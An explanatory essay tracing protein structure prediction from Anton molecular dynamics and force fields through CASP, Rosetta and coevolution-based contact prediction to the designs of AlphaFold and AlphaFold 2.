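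D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, instead built a computer called Anton solely for molecular dynamics. The longest published all-atom simulation of a protein had covered 10 microseconds and taken more than three months on a supercomputer. *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010) reports a simulation covering one millisecond. John Jumper, who later led the development of AlphaFold 2, was a coauthor.

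They also started villin and a small protein called FiP35 as fully stretched chains. Villin folded after 68 microseconds and FiP35 after 38, both to within about 1 Å of their crystal structures. In two further runs at a higher temperature, FiP35 folded and unfolded 15 times in all. Its average folding time was 10 microseconds, close to the 14 that experimenters had measured.

A year later, in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011) used one force field to simulate 12 proteins of 10 to 80 residues, some made of helices, some of sheets and some of both. Each run lasted between 100 microseconds and 1 millisecond. The runs totaled about 8 milliseconds and contained more than 400 folding or unfolding events, with at least ten of each for every protein. For 8 of the 12, the most representative folded structure was within 2 Å RMSD of the measured one. The researchers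 picked that structure by grouping similar snapshots, not by choosing the snapshot closest to the measured structure.

This was strong evidence that the physical approach was sound in principle, since a single formula had folded very different chains without a template for any of them. But the proteins were favorable choices, because all of them were small, folded unusually fast and had no disulfide bonds. Anfinsen's ribonuclease, with 124 residues and four disulfide bonds, would not have qualified. One of the original 12, the Engrailed homeodomain, was unstable in simulation though it is stable in nature, so the researchers replaced it with a relative of the same shape.

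### Why simulation did not become a general predictor

A folded protein is typically only 5 to 10 kcal/mol more stable than the unfolded chain. A single hydrogen bond contributes roughly 1 to 4 kcal/mol, and a protein has many of them. In a vacuum, the attraction between two opposite unit charges 3 Å apart would be about 110 kcal/mol, although water cancels most of this. Stability is therefore a small difference between large totals. In a protein of 100 residues, an error of 0.1 kcal/mol per residue that always favored the same wrong shape would add up to 10 kcal/mol, enough to make that shape appear the most stable. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* (2012) makes the same point, and adds that because folding moves the whole chain, it amplifies small errors in energy terms such as the one for twisting the backbone.

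When a simulation failed, researchers often could not tell whether the force field was wrong or the run was too short. In the 10-microsecond simulation that held the record before Anton, the protein FiP35 did not reach its native structure (Freddolino, Liu and colleagues, 2008, *Ten-microsecond molecular dynamics simulation of a fast-folding WW domain*). To find out why, Freddolino, Park and colleagues (2009), in *Force Field Bias in Protein Folding Simulations*, calculated the free energy difference between misfolded and folded states of a closely related protein. According to a University of Illinois summary of their study, there were subtle errors in the interactions, large enough to upset the energy balance. A longer run with the same force field would probably have settled more firmly into the wrong structure.

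Force fields then improved but remained imperfect. In the Anton simulations, FiP35 folded to the right shape but melted about 40°C too high, so the simulation overestimated its stability. The largest deviations among the 12 proteins were all in three-helix bundles, which Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues took as a hint of a remaining flaw in the force field.

Time was just as serious a limit. Known folding rates differ by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the Anton proteins were at the fast end. With steps of two femtoseconds, simulating a single folding event that lasts one second takes 5 × 10¹⁴ steps, about a thousand times as many as a millisecond run. Simulations of larger proteins also include more atoms and more water, so each step takes longer. *Mapping cryptic phosphorylation sites in the human proteome* (2025) estimates that one successful folding run typically requires about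 a million particles and 10¹² to 10¹⁵ steps. That is still several orders of magnitude beyond what the most powerful special-purpose machines can handle.

Dill and his colleagues tried a shortcut called the zipping and assembly method. They simulated pieces of eight residues separately, extended or joined the pieces that held a stable shape, and fixed the stable contacts in place with artificial springs. Using 70 processors for six months, they predicted eight of nine small proteins to within about 2.5 Å of their known structures. The ninth was about 6 Å off because the force field made incorrect pairs of charged side chains too stable. The method did less well in the 2006 round of CASP. It got the overall arrangement roughly right for four proteins, but segments of more than 40 residues had an average error of 5.9 Å.

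Other programs searched more freely for the shape with the lowest energy. The 2026 essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, by a researcher who entered the field in 2017, says this rarely worked because the energy functions were crude and the landscape was full of false minima. Assembling candidates from fragments of known structures made the search much smaller, but relied on the archive as well as physics. By 2008, Dill, Ozkan and colleagues already described structure prediction as a problem of inference and machine learning as much as of physics.

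### What the theory explained

Researchers also used the physics of folding to study its speed, its route and the stability of the result.

The best-known finding about folding speed came from Kevin Plaxco, Kim Simons and David Baker. They calculated the average distance along the chain between amino acids that touch in the folded protein, as a fraction of the chain's length. Proteins whose contacts are mostly between near neighbors in the sequence, such as those made of helices, usually fold faster than proteins rich in sheets, probably because a chain closes a small loop more quickly than a large one. In a set of 48 proteins, the correlation between this measure and the logarithm of the folding rate had a magnitude of 0.75, so the measure accounted for more than half of the variation.

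Experimenters study folding pathways by changing one residue and measuring the effect on the folding rate and on stability. The ratio of the two effects, on logarithmic scales, is the φ-value. A value near 1 suggests that the residue's surroundings already have their native structure at the slowest stage of folding, and a value near 0 suggests that this structure forms later. Shaw and colleagues compared φ-values from their simulations with those measured in a relative of FiP35. Both sets indicated that one of the protein's two hairpins forms first and that this is the slow step. The match was imperfect, and for one mutation, two ways of calculating φ from the simulations gave 0.2 and 0.8.

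Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues found more generally that bits of native structure repeatedly form and dissolve in the unfolded chain, and that those that appear most often there tend to form first during folding. Most of the 12 proteins had one dominant route with small variations, though two clearly had two routes. The researchers cautioned that larger proteins might have several. They also noted that the field had many theories of folding and no consensus on which, if any, was correct, so their work was a substantial advance on the question of pathways but did not settle it.

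Theorists could explain that heat unfolds proteins because the entropy that opposes folding counts for more as the temperature rises. Experimenters found that some jumbled sequences still fold to the expected structure if they keep the original pattern of oily and water-loving residues, which is good evidence that the oily core is important. In *Protein folding kinetics and thermodynamics from atomistic simulation*, Piana, Lindorff-Larsen and Shaw used simulations to calculate folding rates, free energies and heat capacities for four variants of villin, and compared them with experiment.

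Much of this theory starts from a known structure. Plaxco and his colleagues needed the native contacts to calculate their measure of distance along the chain. In a popular class of simulations called Gō models, researchers build the native structure into the energy function, which draws the chain toward that structure, and then study how it gets there. These methods can explain how a protein reaches a known structure, but they cannot predict an unknown one.

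## 1994 to 2018: blind tests, borrowed structures and coevolution

### How the blind test works

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting structure from sequence. Some used simplified physical models, and others fitted new sequences to known folds. But the methods did much worse on real problems. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of the successes may have been "postdictions", made by predictors who already knew the answer. This can happen without cheating. A researcher who keeps adjusting a program after poor results on a solved protein gradually fits the program to that protein.

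John Moult and colleagues set up CASP to rule this out. In *Blindfold predictions*, a notice to crystallographers, Moult asked for the sequences of proteins whose structures were nearly finished but still unpublished. A trial request to 12 laboratories had produced six. *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* (Moult, Pedersen and colleagues, 1995) describes the first round. The organizers gathered information on 33 proteins, put the sequences online, and set a deadline for each, revising it as the experimenters' work progressed. Thirty-five teams took part between March and October 1994, and 24 of the proteins received at least one prediction. Three independent teams of assessors compared the predictions with the measured structures. In December the participants met in California to work out what had gone wrong.

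Predictors cannot see the structures, and assessors do not know who made each prediction. The organizers have kept this design ever since. In the thirteenth round, CASP13 in 2018, automated servers had 72 hours for each target and other groups had three weeks. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 98 groups from 21 countries submitted more than 57,000 predictions. The test still relies on experimenters sharing unpublished work. *Target highlights in CASP13* reports that 36 laboratories offered 75 proteins and complexes that year. The organizers canceled eight of them because the structure was not ready in time or information about it came out early.

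CASP sorts its targets by how closely they resemble proteins in the archive. It classes a target as template-based modeling if a sequence search finds a relative of known structure, and as free modeling if the search finds none. Some targets fall in between. Without this division, a method that only copied known structures could earn a high average score on a round of easy targets.

Expectations for prediction from physics alone were very low in 1994. The organizers would count any significant resemblance to the real structure, even a rough outline of the fold, as a success. Nearly all the leading groups in the other categories took part, but four researchers the organizers considered important in physics-based prediction submitted nothing. In the second round, the free-modeling results were slightly better than random.

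### Copying the structure of a relative

Template modeling was the method that worked in the first round. Modelers search the Protein Data Bank for a protein with a similar sequence, line up the two sequences, and copy the backbone wherever they match. They then replace the side chains that differ, build any loops the template lacks, and make small adjustments. As a rule of thumb, a template is useful if about 25 to 30% of its residues are identical to the target's, according to *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*.

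The rule works because structure changes much more slowly than sequence. A mutation that ruins the fold usually ruins the function too, so related proteins keep the same overall shape after most of their residues have changed. Many relatives well below 25% identity still share a fold, but they are hard to recognize because at that level a true relative looks much like an unrelated protein that matches by chance.

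Better search tools therefore brought most of the progress between 1998 and 2002. A program can collect the target's close relatives, record which residues occur at each position, and search with that record instead of the target's sequence alone. A position that is always glycine then counts for more than one that varies freely, and the search finds more distant relatives. Another approach, threading, places the target's sequence onto each structure in a library of known folds and scores the fit.

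Physics added little to these models. Lupas and colleagues report that in the first round predictors found it hard to make a model closer to the target than the template was. Energy minimization, which shifts the atoms to lower the model's calculated energy, seemed only to make the errors worse.

### Rosetta and statistical potentials

A protein with no recognizable relative can still resemble proteins in the archive over short stretches. For each short window of the target, typically three or nine residues, the program Rosetta, from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, finds pieces of known structures with similar local sequences. The pieces can come from unrelated proteins, and they provide a list of plausible shapes for that part of the chain.

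Rosetta then assembles the whole chain by trial and error:

1. It starts with an extended chain and picks a window at random.
2. It gives that window the shape of one of the candidate fragments, which swings the rest of the chain to a new position.
3. It scores the result. If the score E has fallen, it keeps the change. If E has risen by ΔE, it keeps the change with probability e^(−ΔE/T).
4. It repeats this many thousands of times while lowering T, so that harmful changes become less and less likely to survive.

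The last step is called simulated annealing. One run can easily end in a poor arrangement, so the modeler repeats the whole procedure many times and compares the results.

Much of the score comes from the archive too. A statistical potential turns the frequency of an arrangement into something like an energy:

E = −kT ln(P observed / P reference)

Suppose that 6% of leucine-valine pairs in known structures are between 5 and 6 Å apart, and that 3% would be if the type of residue made no difference. With kT at 0.6 kcal/mol, E is −0.6 × ln 2, or about −0.4 kcal/mol, so the program favors this distance. If the observed figure were 1.5%, E would be about +0.4 kcal/mol. The program adds up these terms for every pair in a candidate structure.

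The E in this formula is a useful score but only loosely an energy. In a system at equilibrium, states with lower energy occur more often, in proportion to e^(−E/kT), and the formula reverses this law to calculate energies from frequencies. But the archive is a collection of different proteins that laboratories chose to study, not a system at equilibrium. The frequencies also mix direct and indirect effects. Two oily residues may often be neighbors because both avoid water, even if they barely attract each other.

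Accounts of this period differ because its programs mixed physics with statistics from known structures. Baek and Baker (2022) write in *Deep learning and protein structure modeling* that until recently the field relied almost entirely on physically based models. The main paper on the first AlphaFold, *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020), describes the most successful free-modeling programs as minimizing a potential built from summary statistics of the archive. Rosetta fits both descriptions. It searches for a minimum, as Anfinsen's hypothesis suggests, and includes some terms from physics, such as one that keeps atoms from overlapping, but its fragments and many of its preferences come from measured structures.

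Fragment assembly made good models of small proteins, as *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* notes. It did not extend well to large ones, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with chain length.

### A flat decade

Free modeling then stopped improving. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a 2018 blog post, AlQuraishi describes about ten years of almost complete stagnation before the 2012 round. Using the best score for each target, Lupas and colleagues date the standstill from 2002 to 2016. Near the end of this period, the best models of hard targets scored around 40 on GDT_TS, below the 50 or so that usually indicates a correct fold.

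*Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) reports two smaller gains: modelers had become better at improving on the best single template, and automatic servers were catching up with human experts.

The archive grew more than fivefold between 1999 and 2009, so a shortage of new structures can't be the whole explanation. New structures did help by providing templates for more proteins. CASP's trend lines don't show this benefit because they compare targets of similar difficulty, and a protein that gains a template becomes an easier target. For proteins that still had no template, fragment assembly and statistical potentials apparently gained little from a larger archive.

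### Contacts from related sequences

The next advance came from databases of protein sequences, which were growing much faster than the archive of structures. If two residues touch, a mutation in one may damage the protein unless the other changes to compensate. For example, if a large residue replaces a small one, a smaller residue may replace its neighbor. Over millions of years this leaves correlated changes at the two positions. Researchers can look for them in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table with one row for each related protein and one column for each position.

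Biologists proposed predicting contacts this way in the early 1990s, but the results were poor for many years. CASP scores a predictor's most confident contacts between residues at least 24 positions apart in the sequence. It counts one contact for every five residues in the protein, so a protein of 100 residues is scored on 20 contacts. The best groups got about 20% right, or four of the 20.

The main obstacle was that correlations spread to positions that don't touch. In a simple example, positions A, B and C each hold either an oily residue (+1) or a water-loving one (−1), with both kinds equally common. A touches B and B touches C, but A and C are far apart. If touching residues are of the same kind in 88% of sequences, their correlation is the share that match minus the share that don't, or 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

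A and C match when both touching pairs match (about 78% of sequences, from 0.88 × 0.88) or when neither does (about 1%). They therefore match in 79% of sequences, and their correlation is 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58. A researcher who accepted every pair above 0.5 would report a false contact between A and C. In a real protein, a touching pair that is weakly coupled can easily have a lower correlation than a non-touching pair like A and C.

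The remedy is to consider all positions at once, for example by inverting the matrix of their correlations, which has 1s on the diagonal. For three positions, each off-diagonal entry of the inverse is the product of the other two correlations minus the pair's own correlation, divided by a number that is the same for every pair (here 0.176). For A and C this gives (0.76 × 0.76 − 0.58) / 0.176, which is zero apart from rounding. For A and B it gives (0.58 × 0.76 − 0.76) / 0.176, or about −1.81.

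| Pair | In contact? | Correlation | Entry in the inverse matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 0.76 | −1.81 |
| B and C | Yes | 0.76 | −1.81 |
| A and C | No | 0.58 | 0 |

The link through B fully accounts for the correlation between A and C. A large negative entry indicates a direct link between positions that tend to match.

Direct coupling analysis applies the same idea to real alignments, in which each position can hold any of 20 amino acids or a gap. It uses a Potts model, which physicists devised to study magnets. The model gives every possible sequence a₁, a₂, …, a_L a probability:

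P(a₁, …, a_L) = (1/Z) exp[ Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ eᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ]

The first sum covers all positions, and hᵢ(aᵢ) is high if position i favors that amino acid. The second sum covers all pairs of positions, and eᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) is high if that combination occurs more often than the rest of the model would predict. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among all models that reproduce the alignment's single-residue and pair frequencies, this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond them. The three-position example is a Potts model with two residue types, in which each touching pair has a coupling of +1 when the residues match and −1 when they do not.

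An exact fit is impossible for a typical protein because, with 100 positions, Z is a sum over 21¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³², sequences. Researchers use approximations instead. The mean-field version inverts a matrix of correlations, much as above. It would estimate the coupling between A and B as 1.81 when the true value is 1. This error does little harm because only the ranking of the pairs matters. Another version, pseudolikelihood, adjusts the couplings until the model predicts each residue well from all the others in the same sequence. *Fast and Accurate Multivariate Gaussian Modeling of Protein Families* lists these alongside PSICOV, which estimates an inverse matrix with most of its entries at zero.

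Each pair of positions has 441 couplings (21 × 21), which researchers have to reduce to one score. *Molecular evolution of HIV-1 integrase* squares the couplings, adds them up and takes the square root. It also gives less weight to groups of very similar sequences, which share many residues simply because they have a recent common ancestor.

A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs and more than two million couplings, so these methods need large alignments. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the minimum at several hundred suitable sequences. AlQuraishi (2019), in *AlphaFold at CASP13*, says alignments often contain 100,000 to a million. He traces the basic method to work from 1999 that tested it only on simulated proteins, because no real family had enough known sequences. It began to work on real proteins about ten years later, after sequencing became much cheaper.

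Better contact prediction in the 2010s seems to have required both larger sequence databases and a way to treat indirect correlations. Some researchers give the databases most of the credit, while Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the treatment of indirect correlations the key advance. The 1999 method had the right statistics but too few sequences, and simple pairwise methods stayed near 20% precision even as the databases grew. Precision rose slightly at CASP in 2014, when most free-modeling targets still had few known relatives, and reached 47% in 2016.

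Direct coupling analysis finds contacts without known structures or any knowledge of forces, although its formula comes from physics. The first groups to succeed with it passed the contacts to a program that searches for a shape consistent with a list of distances. Others added the contacts to Rosetta's score, so that the search favored shapes in which the predicted pairs touched.

### Neural networks trained on contact maps

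A table of couplings is noisy, but real contacts form patterns. Two neighboring strands of a sheet produce a diagonal line of contacts in the table, and two packed helices produce a line of regularly spaced spots. An isolated high score is therefore more likely to be a mistake than one that continues a line. A person could write rules for recognizing these patterns, but a neural network can learn them from proteins of known structure.

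Deep learning first appeared in contact prediction at CASP in 2012, according to *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019). David Jones's MetaPSICOV combined the results of several coevolution methods. Jinbo Xu's group then built a much deeper convolutional network for its program RaptorX, and treated the table of couplings as an image. Each layer of the network computes a new value for every cell from the cells around it, so after many layers a cell's value depends on a large part of the table. The final layer gives the probability that each pair of residues is in contact.

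The best precision of contact predictions at CASP rose from 47% in 2016 to 70% in 2018, and several groups did about equally well. For 10 of the 31 free-modeling targets, the best group's most confident contacts were all correct. The networks also needed fewer related sequences. *Recent developments in deep learning applied to protein structure prediction* (Kandathil, Greener and Jones, 2019) calls this surprising at first glance, because a small alignment contains so little information about coevolution. A likely reason is that the networks had learned from the archive what contact maps usually look like and used that to fill in what the alignment lacked.

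Shortly before the 2018 results came out, Xu's group published a version of RaptorX that predicted distances. The earlier network estimated whether two residues were within 8 Å of each other. The new one gave a probability for each of a series of distance ranges, such as a 10% chance that the distance was between 4 and 4.5 Å. The group used the mean and spread of this distribution to set upper and lower limits on each distance, then searched for a structure within those limits. According to AlQuraishi, the seemingly simple switch to predicting distances had a surprisingly large effect.

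### The first AlphaFold

DeepMind, then known mainly for programs that played games, entered CASP for the first time in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold, also predicted distances. The input for each pair of residues included the full set of Potts couplings from the alignment, which are coevolution statistics that other scientists had developed. The output was a probability for each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 Å.

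Senior and colleagues trained the network on 29,427 protein domains from the PDB. The archive held 146,000 proteins at the time, according to The Register's *DeepMind quits playing games with AI, ups the protein stakes* (2018). The team used far fewer because it kept only one representative of each group of similar sequences. It set aside another 1,820 domains for testing and kept each family of related domains within a single set, so that the network could not score well just by memorizing similar domains.

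The team trained the network on blocks of 64 by 64 residue pairs and shifted the blocks each time a domain came up, so one protein could provide thousands of different examples. It also left out half of each alignment at random so that the network would learn to work with fewer sequences.

To get from distances to a structure, AlphaFold used the same kind of formula as the older statistical potentials:

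V = −Σ ln[ P(dᵢⱼ given the sequence and alignment) / P(dᵢⱼ given the length of the protein) ]

The sum covers all pairs of residues, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between residues i and j in the candidate structure. A second, smaller network, trained without sequences, supplied the probability in the denominator. If the main network assigns a distance a probability of 30% and the smaller one assigns it 3%, that pair contributes −ln 10, or about −2.3. AlphaFold fitted a smooth curve through the values for the 64 ranges so that V had a slope everywhere.

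Force fields and statistical potentials like Rosetta's are meant to apply to every protein, but AlphaFold produced a new potential for each one. AlQuraishi points out that this potential depends entirely on the protein's alignment and is very smooth, with a minimum close to the average structure of the protein's family. It has few of the false minima that trapped earlier programs. It gives no information about the forces on the atoms and is useless for unrelated proteins.

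Because V was smooth, AlphaFold could find a low point by gradient descent. The shape of the backbone depends mainly on two angles per residue, so a protein of 155 residues has 310 angles to set. The program calculates how V changes with each angle, moves all the angles slightly in the direction that lowers V, and repeats:

new angle = old angle − step size × slope of V

AlphaFold used a version of this rule that chooses its steps more efficiently. In one example from the paper, a run of 1,200 steps turned a loose chain into a compact structure. The team made about 5,000 runs for each protein, many starting from the best structures so far, with random changes to the angles. DeepMind had begun the competition with fragment assembly and switched to gradient descent partway through, when it found that this worked better.

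The final potential also had terms for the backbone angles and a Rosetta term for overlapping atoms. Senior and colleagues tested what each part contributed using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* explains that values above 0.5 indicate the same fold. The full system averaged about 0.64 on 377 test domains. Removing the distance predictions lowered the average to 0.27, while removing Rosetta's overlap term made only a slight difference. A final adjustment with Rosetta's own energy function added 0.007. By this stage, the data largely determined the structures, and physics did little more than refine them.

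AlphaFold came first in free modeling by an unusually wide margin. Assessors measured how many standard deviations each group's model was above the average for each target and added up the results. AlphaFold scored 52.8, and the next group, Yang Zhang's, scored 36.6. AlphaFold reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of the 43 domains that had no template or only a doubtful one, compared with 14 for the next best method. Although it used no templates, on targets that had them it ranked fourth when groups were judged by their first model and first when they were judged by the best of their five.

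DeepMind accounted for only part of the progress. The GDT_TS of the best models of hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60, but AlphaFold made the best model for only about a third of all targets. AlQuraishi calculated that the second-place group had improved about as much as expected from recent rounds, and that AlphaFold added roughly the same amount again. Zhang's group had an elaborate folding program but used only contacts, while Xu's group used distances but had a simple folding program. AlphaFold combined the strengths of both. AlQuraishi guessed that half of its improvement came from its ideas about distances and potentials, and half from a better-engineered network.

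In *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, the CASP assessors Abriata and Dal Peraro named large domains and small alignments as the remaining limitations. A method that depends on an alignment has little data to use when a protein has few known relatives or is newly designed. It is also poorly suited to predicting the effect of a single mutation, because the mutant has almost the same relatives as the original protein.

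AlQuraishi estimated that if progress continued at the 2018 rate, the average GDT_TS for free modeling would reach about 85 in roughly five years. He thought the growth of sequence databases made some further improvement almost certain. But the supply of new protein structures was not accelerating, and he expected that predicting the structure of an arbitrary single sequence would require new ideas.

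## 2020 to 2022: how AlphaFold 2 learned from the archive

DeepMind returned to CASP in 2020 with a completely different program. The first AlphaFold predicted distances between residues, and a separate search turned them into a shape. AlphaFold 2 takes the aligned sequences themselves and produces atomic coordinates, so its designers could adjust every stage of the network to reduce the error in the final structure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the design.

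### From a sequence to two tables

ORF8, a protein of about 100 residues from the virus that causes COVID-19, was one of the more difficult targets that year. AlphaFold 2 begins by using standard search programs to find related sequences in several databases, including the Big Fantastic Database, which holds 2.2 billion sequences in about 66 million families. Many of these sequences come from soil and seawater organisms that nobody has grown in a laboratory. But the prediction for ORF8 relied on only a few dozen sequences, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021).

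The program also looks in the PDB for up to four templates. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) note in *OpenFold* that templates have a minimal effect unless the alignment has few sequences or none.

The network then works on the alignment and on a second table, the pair table, which has a row and a column for every residue. For ORF8 the pair table has about 10,000 cells. Each cell in the alignment table holds 256 numbers, and each cell in the pair table holds 128. At first, a pair-table cell records only which two amino acids it refers to and how far apart they are along the chain, with separations above 32 positions counted as 32. Hayduk (2026) points out in *The Annotated AlphaFold2* that the pair table contains nothing about coevolution at this stage.

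### The Evoformer

The main part of the network, the Evoformer, is a stack of 48 blocks. Each block updates the alignment table, uses it to update the pair table, and then updates the pair table from its own contents.

Much of this work uses attention, a way of combining information from many cells with weights that depend on what the cells contain. From each cell the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update one cell, it multiplies that cell's query by the key of each cell j, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

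weight of j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^score over all cells)

If two cells score 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The network averages the cells' values with these weights and adds the result to the cell it is updating.

The network first applies attention along each row of the alignment table, which combines information from different positions in one sequence. It then applies attention down each column, which combines information from different sequences at one position. In the row step, it adds a number from the pair table to each attention score, so residues that probably touch can exchange more information.

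The next step carries information from the alignment to the pair table. For residues i and j, the network multiplies the numbers at position i by the numbers at position j in each sequence, then averages the products over the sequences. In the earlier example with positions A, B and C, where each residue was +1 or −1, this average is the correlation, 0.76 for the touching pairs and 0.58 for A and C. The real network multiplies lists of learned numbers, so it can detect patterns that a fixed statistic would miss. The first AlphaFold needed ready-made couplings from a Potts model, whereas AlphaFold 2 learns its own measure of coevolution.

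The pair table also has to describe a shape that can exist. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 Å apart. No protein could match a table that put them 20 Å apart. Earlier networks could predict sets of distances that broke this rule, and a folding program then had to find a compromise. AlphaFold 2 updates each pair using all the triangles it belongs to:

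new zᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ + Σₖ aᵢₖ × bⱼₖ

Here zᵢⱼ is the cell for residues i and j. The network computes aᵢₖ and bⱼₖ from the cells that link i and j to another residue k, and the sum covers every k. Another update uses the cells for the opposite direction, from k to i and from k to j, and two more steps apply attention to triangles. These steps make it much easier for the network to learn to keep distances consistent, though they don't guarantee it.

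Triangles may also help with indirect correlations. Direct coupling analysis found that A and C were not in contact by comparing their correlation with the product of the A–B and B–C correlations, 0.76 × 0.76. The sum over k adds up products of this kind, so the Evoformer could learn a similar correction without anyone programming it.

### The structure module

The structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats the three main backbone atoms of each residue as a rigid triangle, whose position and orientation make up a frame. All the frames start at the same point, facing the same way. In each of eight rounds, the module uses attention to pass information between residues, then moves and turns every frame slightly.

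Jumper and colleagues call this a "residue gas" because the residues move independently and the chain may break between neighbors. Unlike Rosetta, which moves a connected chain, AlphaFold 2 can correct all parts of the protein at once and close the gaps later.

Attention in this module also takes account of space. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *AlphaFold*, their lecture notes on the program, give a formula that amounts to:

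score of j = match between query and key + term from the pair table − w × (sum of squared distances between points)

The network generates a few points around each residue, fixed to its frame. The distances between two residues' points affect how much the residues influence each other, and w sets how much these distances matter. Residues that are close together in the current draft therefore influence each other more. Rotating the whole protein leaves these distances unchanged, so the network does not have to learn that a rotated protein is the same protein. A small additional network predicts the side-chain angles.

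The program then feeds its results back to the start and repeats the process, for four passes in all. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling. To see how a prediction develops, they trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 Evoformer blocks, which gave them 192 intermediate structures per protein. For LmrP, a protein of 408 residues, the network found the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, it rearranged the helices and sheets several times and needed nearly its full depth to reach a final model that scored 87 on GDT_TS. The intermediate structures show how the prediction changes, not how the protein physically folds.

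### Confidence scores

AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy. For each residue it gives a pLDDT, its prediction of the lDDT-Cα score on a scale of 0 to 100. Jumper and colleagues compared the average pLDDT with the true score for 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76. Another output, the predicted aligned error, estimates how reliably the program has placed one part of the protein relative to another. This is useful when each domain looks right but the angle between domains is uncertain.

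DeepMind (2021) warned users not to interpret regions with a pLDDT below 50 except as possible disorder. In EMBL's *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe*, Jumper recalls that the team at first had "no idea how to interpret" the long stretches of low confidence in many predictions. They found the explanation in UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences, whose annotations mark disordered regions. Public data therefore helped people understand the network's outputs as well as train it.

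### Training on measured structures

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on PDB structures released by April 30, 2018. Ahdritz and colleagues report about 132,000 unique chains. For each chain, the network received the sequence and related sequences and had to reproduce the measured coordinates.

To offset the archive's many near-copies, the team grouped chains that were at least 40% identical and sampled each chain in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Hundreds of variants of one lysozyme then counted for about as much as a single unusual protein. The network trained on about 10 million examples, each a random stretch of 256 residues, in batches of 128. This took roughly a week on 128 processor cores. Fine-tuning on stretches of 384 residues took another four days.

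The main measure of error was the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). To calculate it, the program lays one residue's predicted frame over its measured frame, finds how far every atom is from its correct position, and repeats this for every frame. Combining the definition in Wu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *FAFE*, with the usual limit of 10 Å gives:

FAPE = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ min(10 Å, |Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ − Tᵢ*⁻¹xⱼ*|)

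There are N frames and M atoms, xⱼ is the position of atom j, and asterisks mark the measured structure. Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ is atom j's position relative to residue i, found by subtracting residue i's position and undoing its rotation. The limit keeps one badly misplaced domain from dominating the total.

Suppose that, relative to residue 10, the alpha carbon of residue 50 should be at (3, 4, 12) Å and the network puts it at (4, 3, 12). Both points are 13 Å from residue 10, so a comparison of distances would show no error, while FAPE would include an error of about 1.4 Å. Measuring positions is especially important for telling a protein from its mirror image, which has the same internal distances. Natural proteins have a definite handedness, and Jumper and colleagues say that AlphaFold 2 learns it mainly from FAPE.

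When a protein has several chains, FAPE gives the network little guidance if one chain is turned nearly all the way around relative to another. Wu and colleagues showed this and blamed it for some of the program's failures with antibodies.

At the same time, the team trained the network to predict the distance range for each pair of residues, much as the first AlphaFold did, and to estimate its own accuracy. They also hid or changed random residues in the alignment and had the network restore them. To do this well, a network must learn which amino acids are usual at each position and how they vary with those at other positions.

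### Self-distillation

DeepMind also found a way to train on sequences alone, without measured structures:

1. The team trained a network on the PDB.
2. It used this network to predict structures for 355,993 varied sequences, with their full alignments.
3. It kept the predictions in which the network was most confident.
4. It trained a new network from scratch, with 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. For the predicted structures, the new network received only part of each alignment.

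Cutting the alignments made self-distillation useful, because the new network had to reach the same answer with less information. Jumper and colleagues report that self-distillation improved accuracy considerably, although a network trained only on PDB structures was already very accurate.

AlphaFold 2 also trained on predicted structures, which seems to conflict with Berman's view that its success depended on keeping models out of the archive. But DeepMind knew which structures were predictions, selected them by confidence, and made them with a network trained on measured structures. Jumper told EMBL that public data were "essential to the development of AlphaFold" and credited their careful curation.

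### Geometry and chemistry in the design

AlphaFold 2 relied on some knowledge of physics and geometry, so Hayduk goes too far in writing that it "skipped the physics entirely". Its designers fixed the arrangement of the main backbone atoms within each residue, so the network never had to learn those bond lengths and angles. They also built in the symmetry of space and arranged the pair updates in triangles. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty for broken links between residues and overlapping atoms. After each prediction, the program adjusts the atoms with Amber, a conventional force field, which removes chemically impossible details but does not improve accuracy as measured by GDT or lDDT-Cα.

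Jumper and colleagues describe the method as a combination of the bioinformatics and physical approaches, and say that this lets it learn far more efficiently from the limited data in the PDB. The designers did not include a formula for the energy of the fold. AlphaFold 2 forms hydrogen bonds correctly, for example, without any score for them. Most of the built-in knowledge is about which shapes are possible, and the network learned from data which of them a given sequence adopts.

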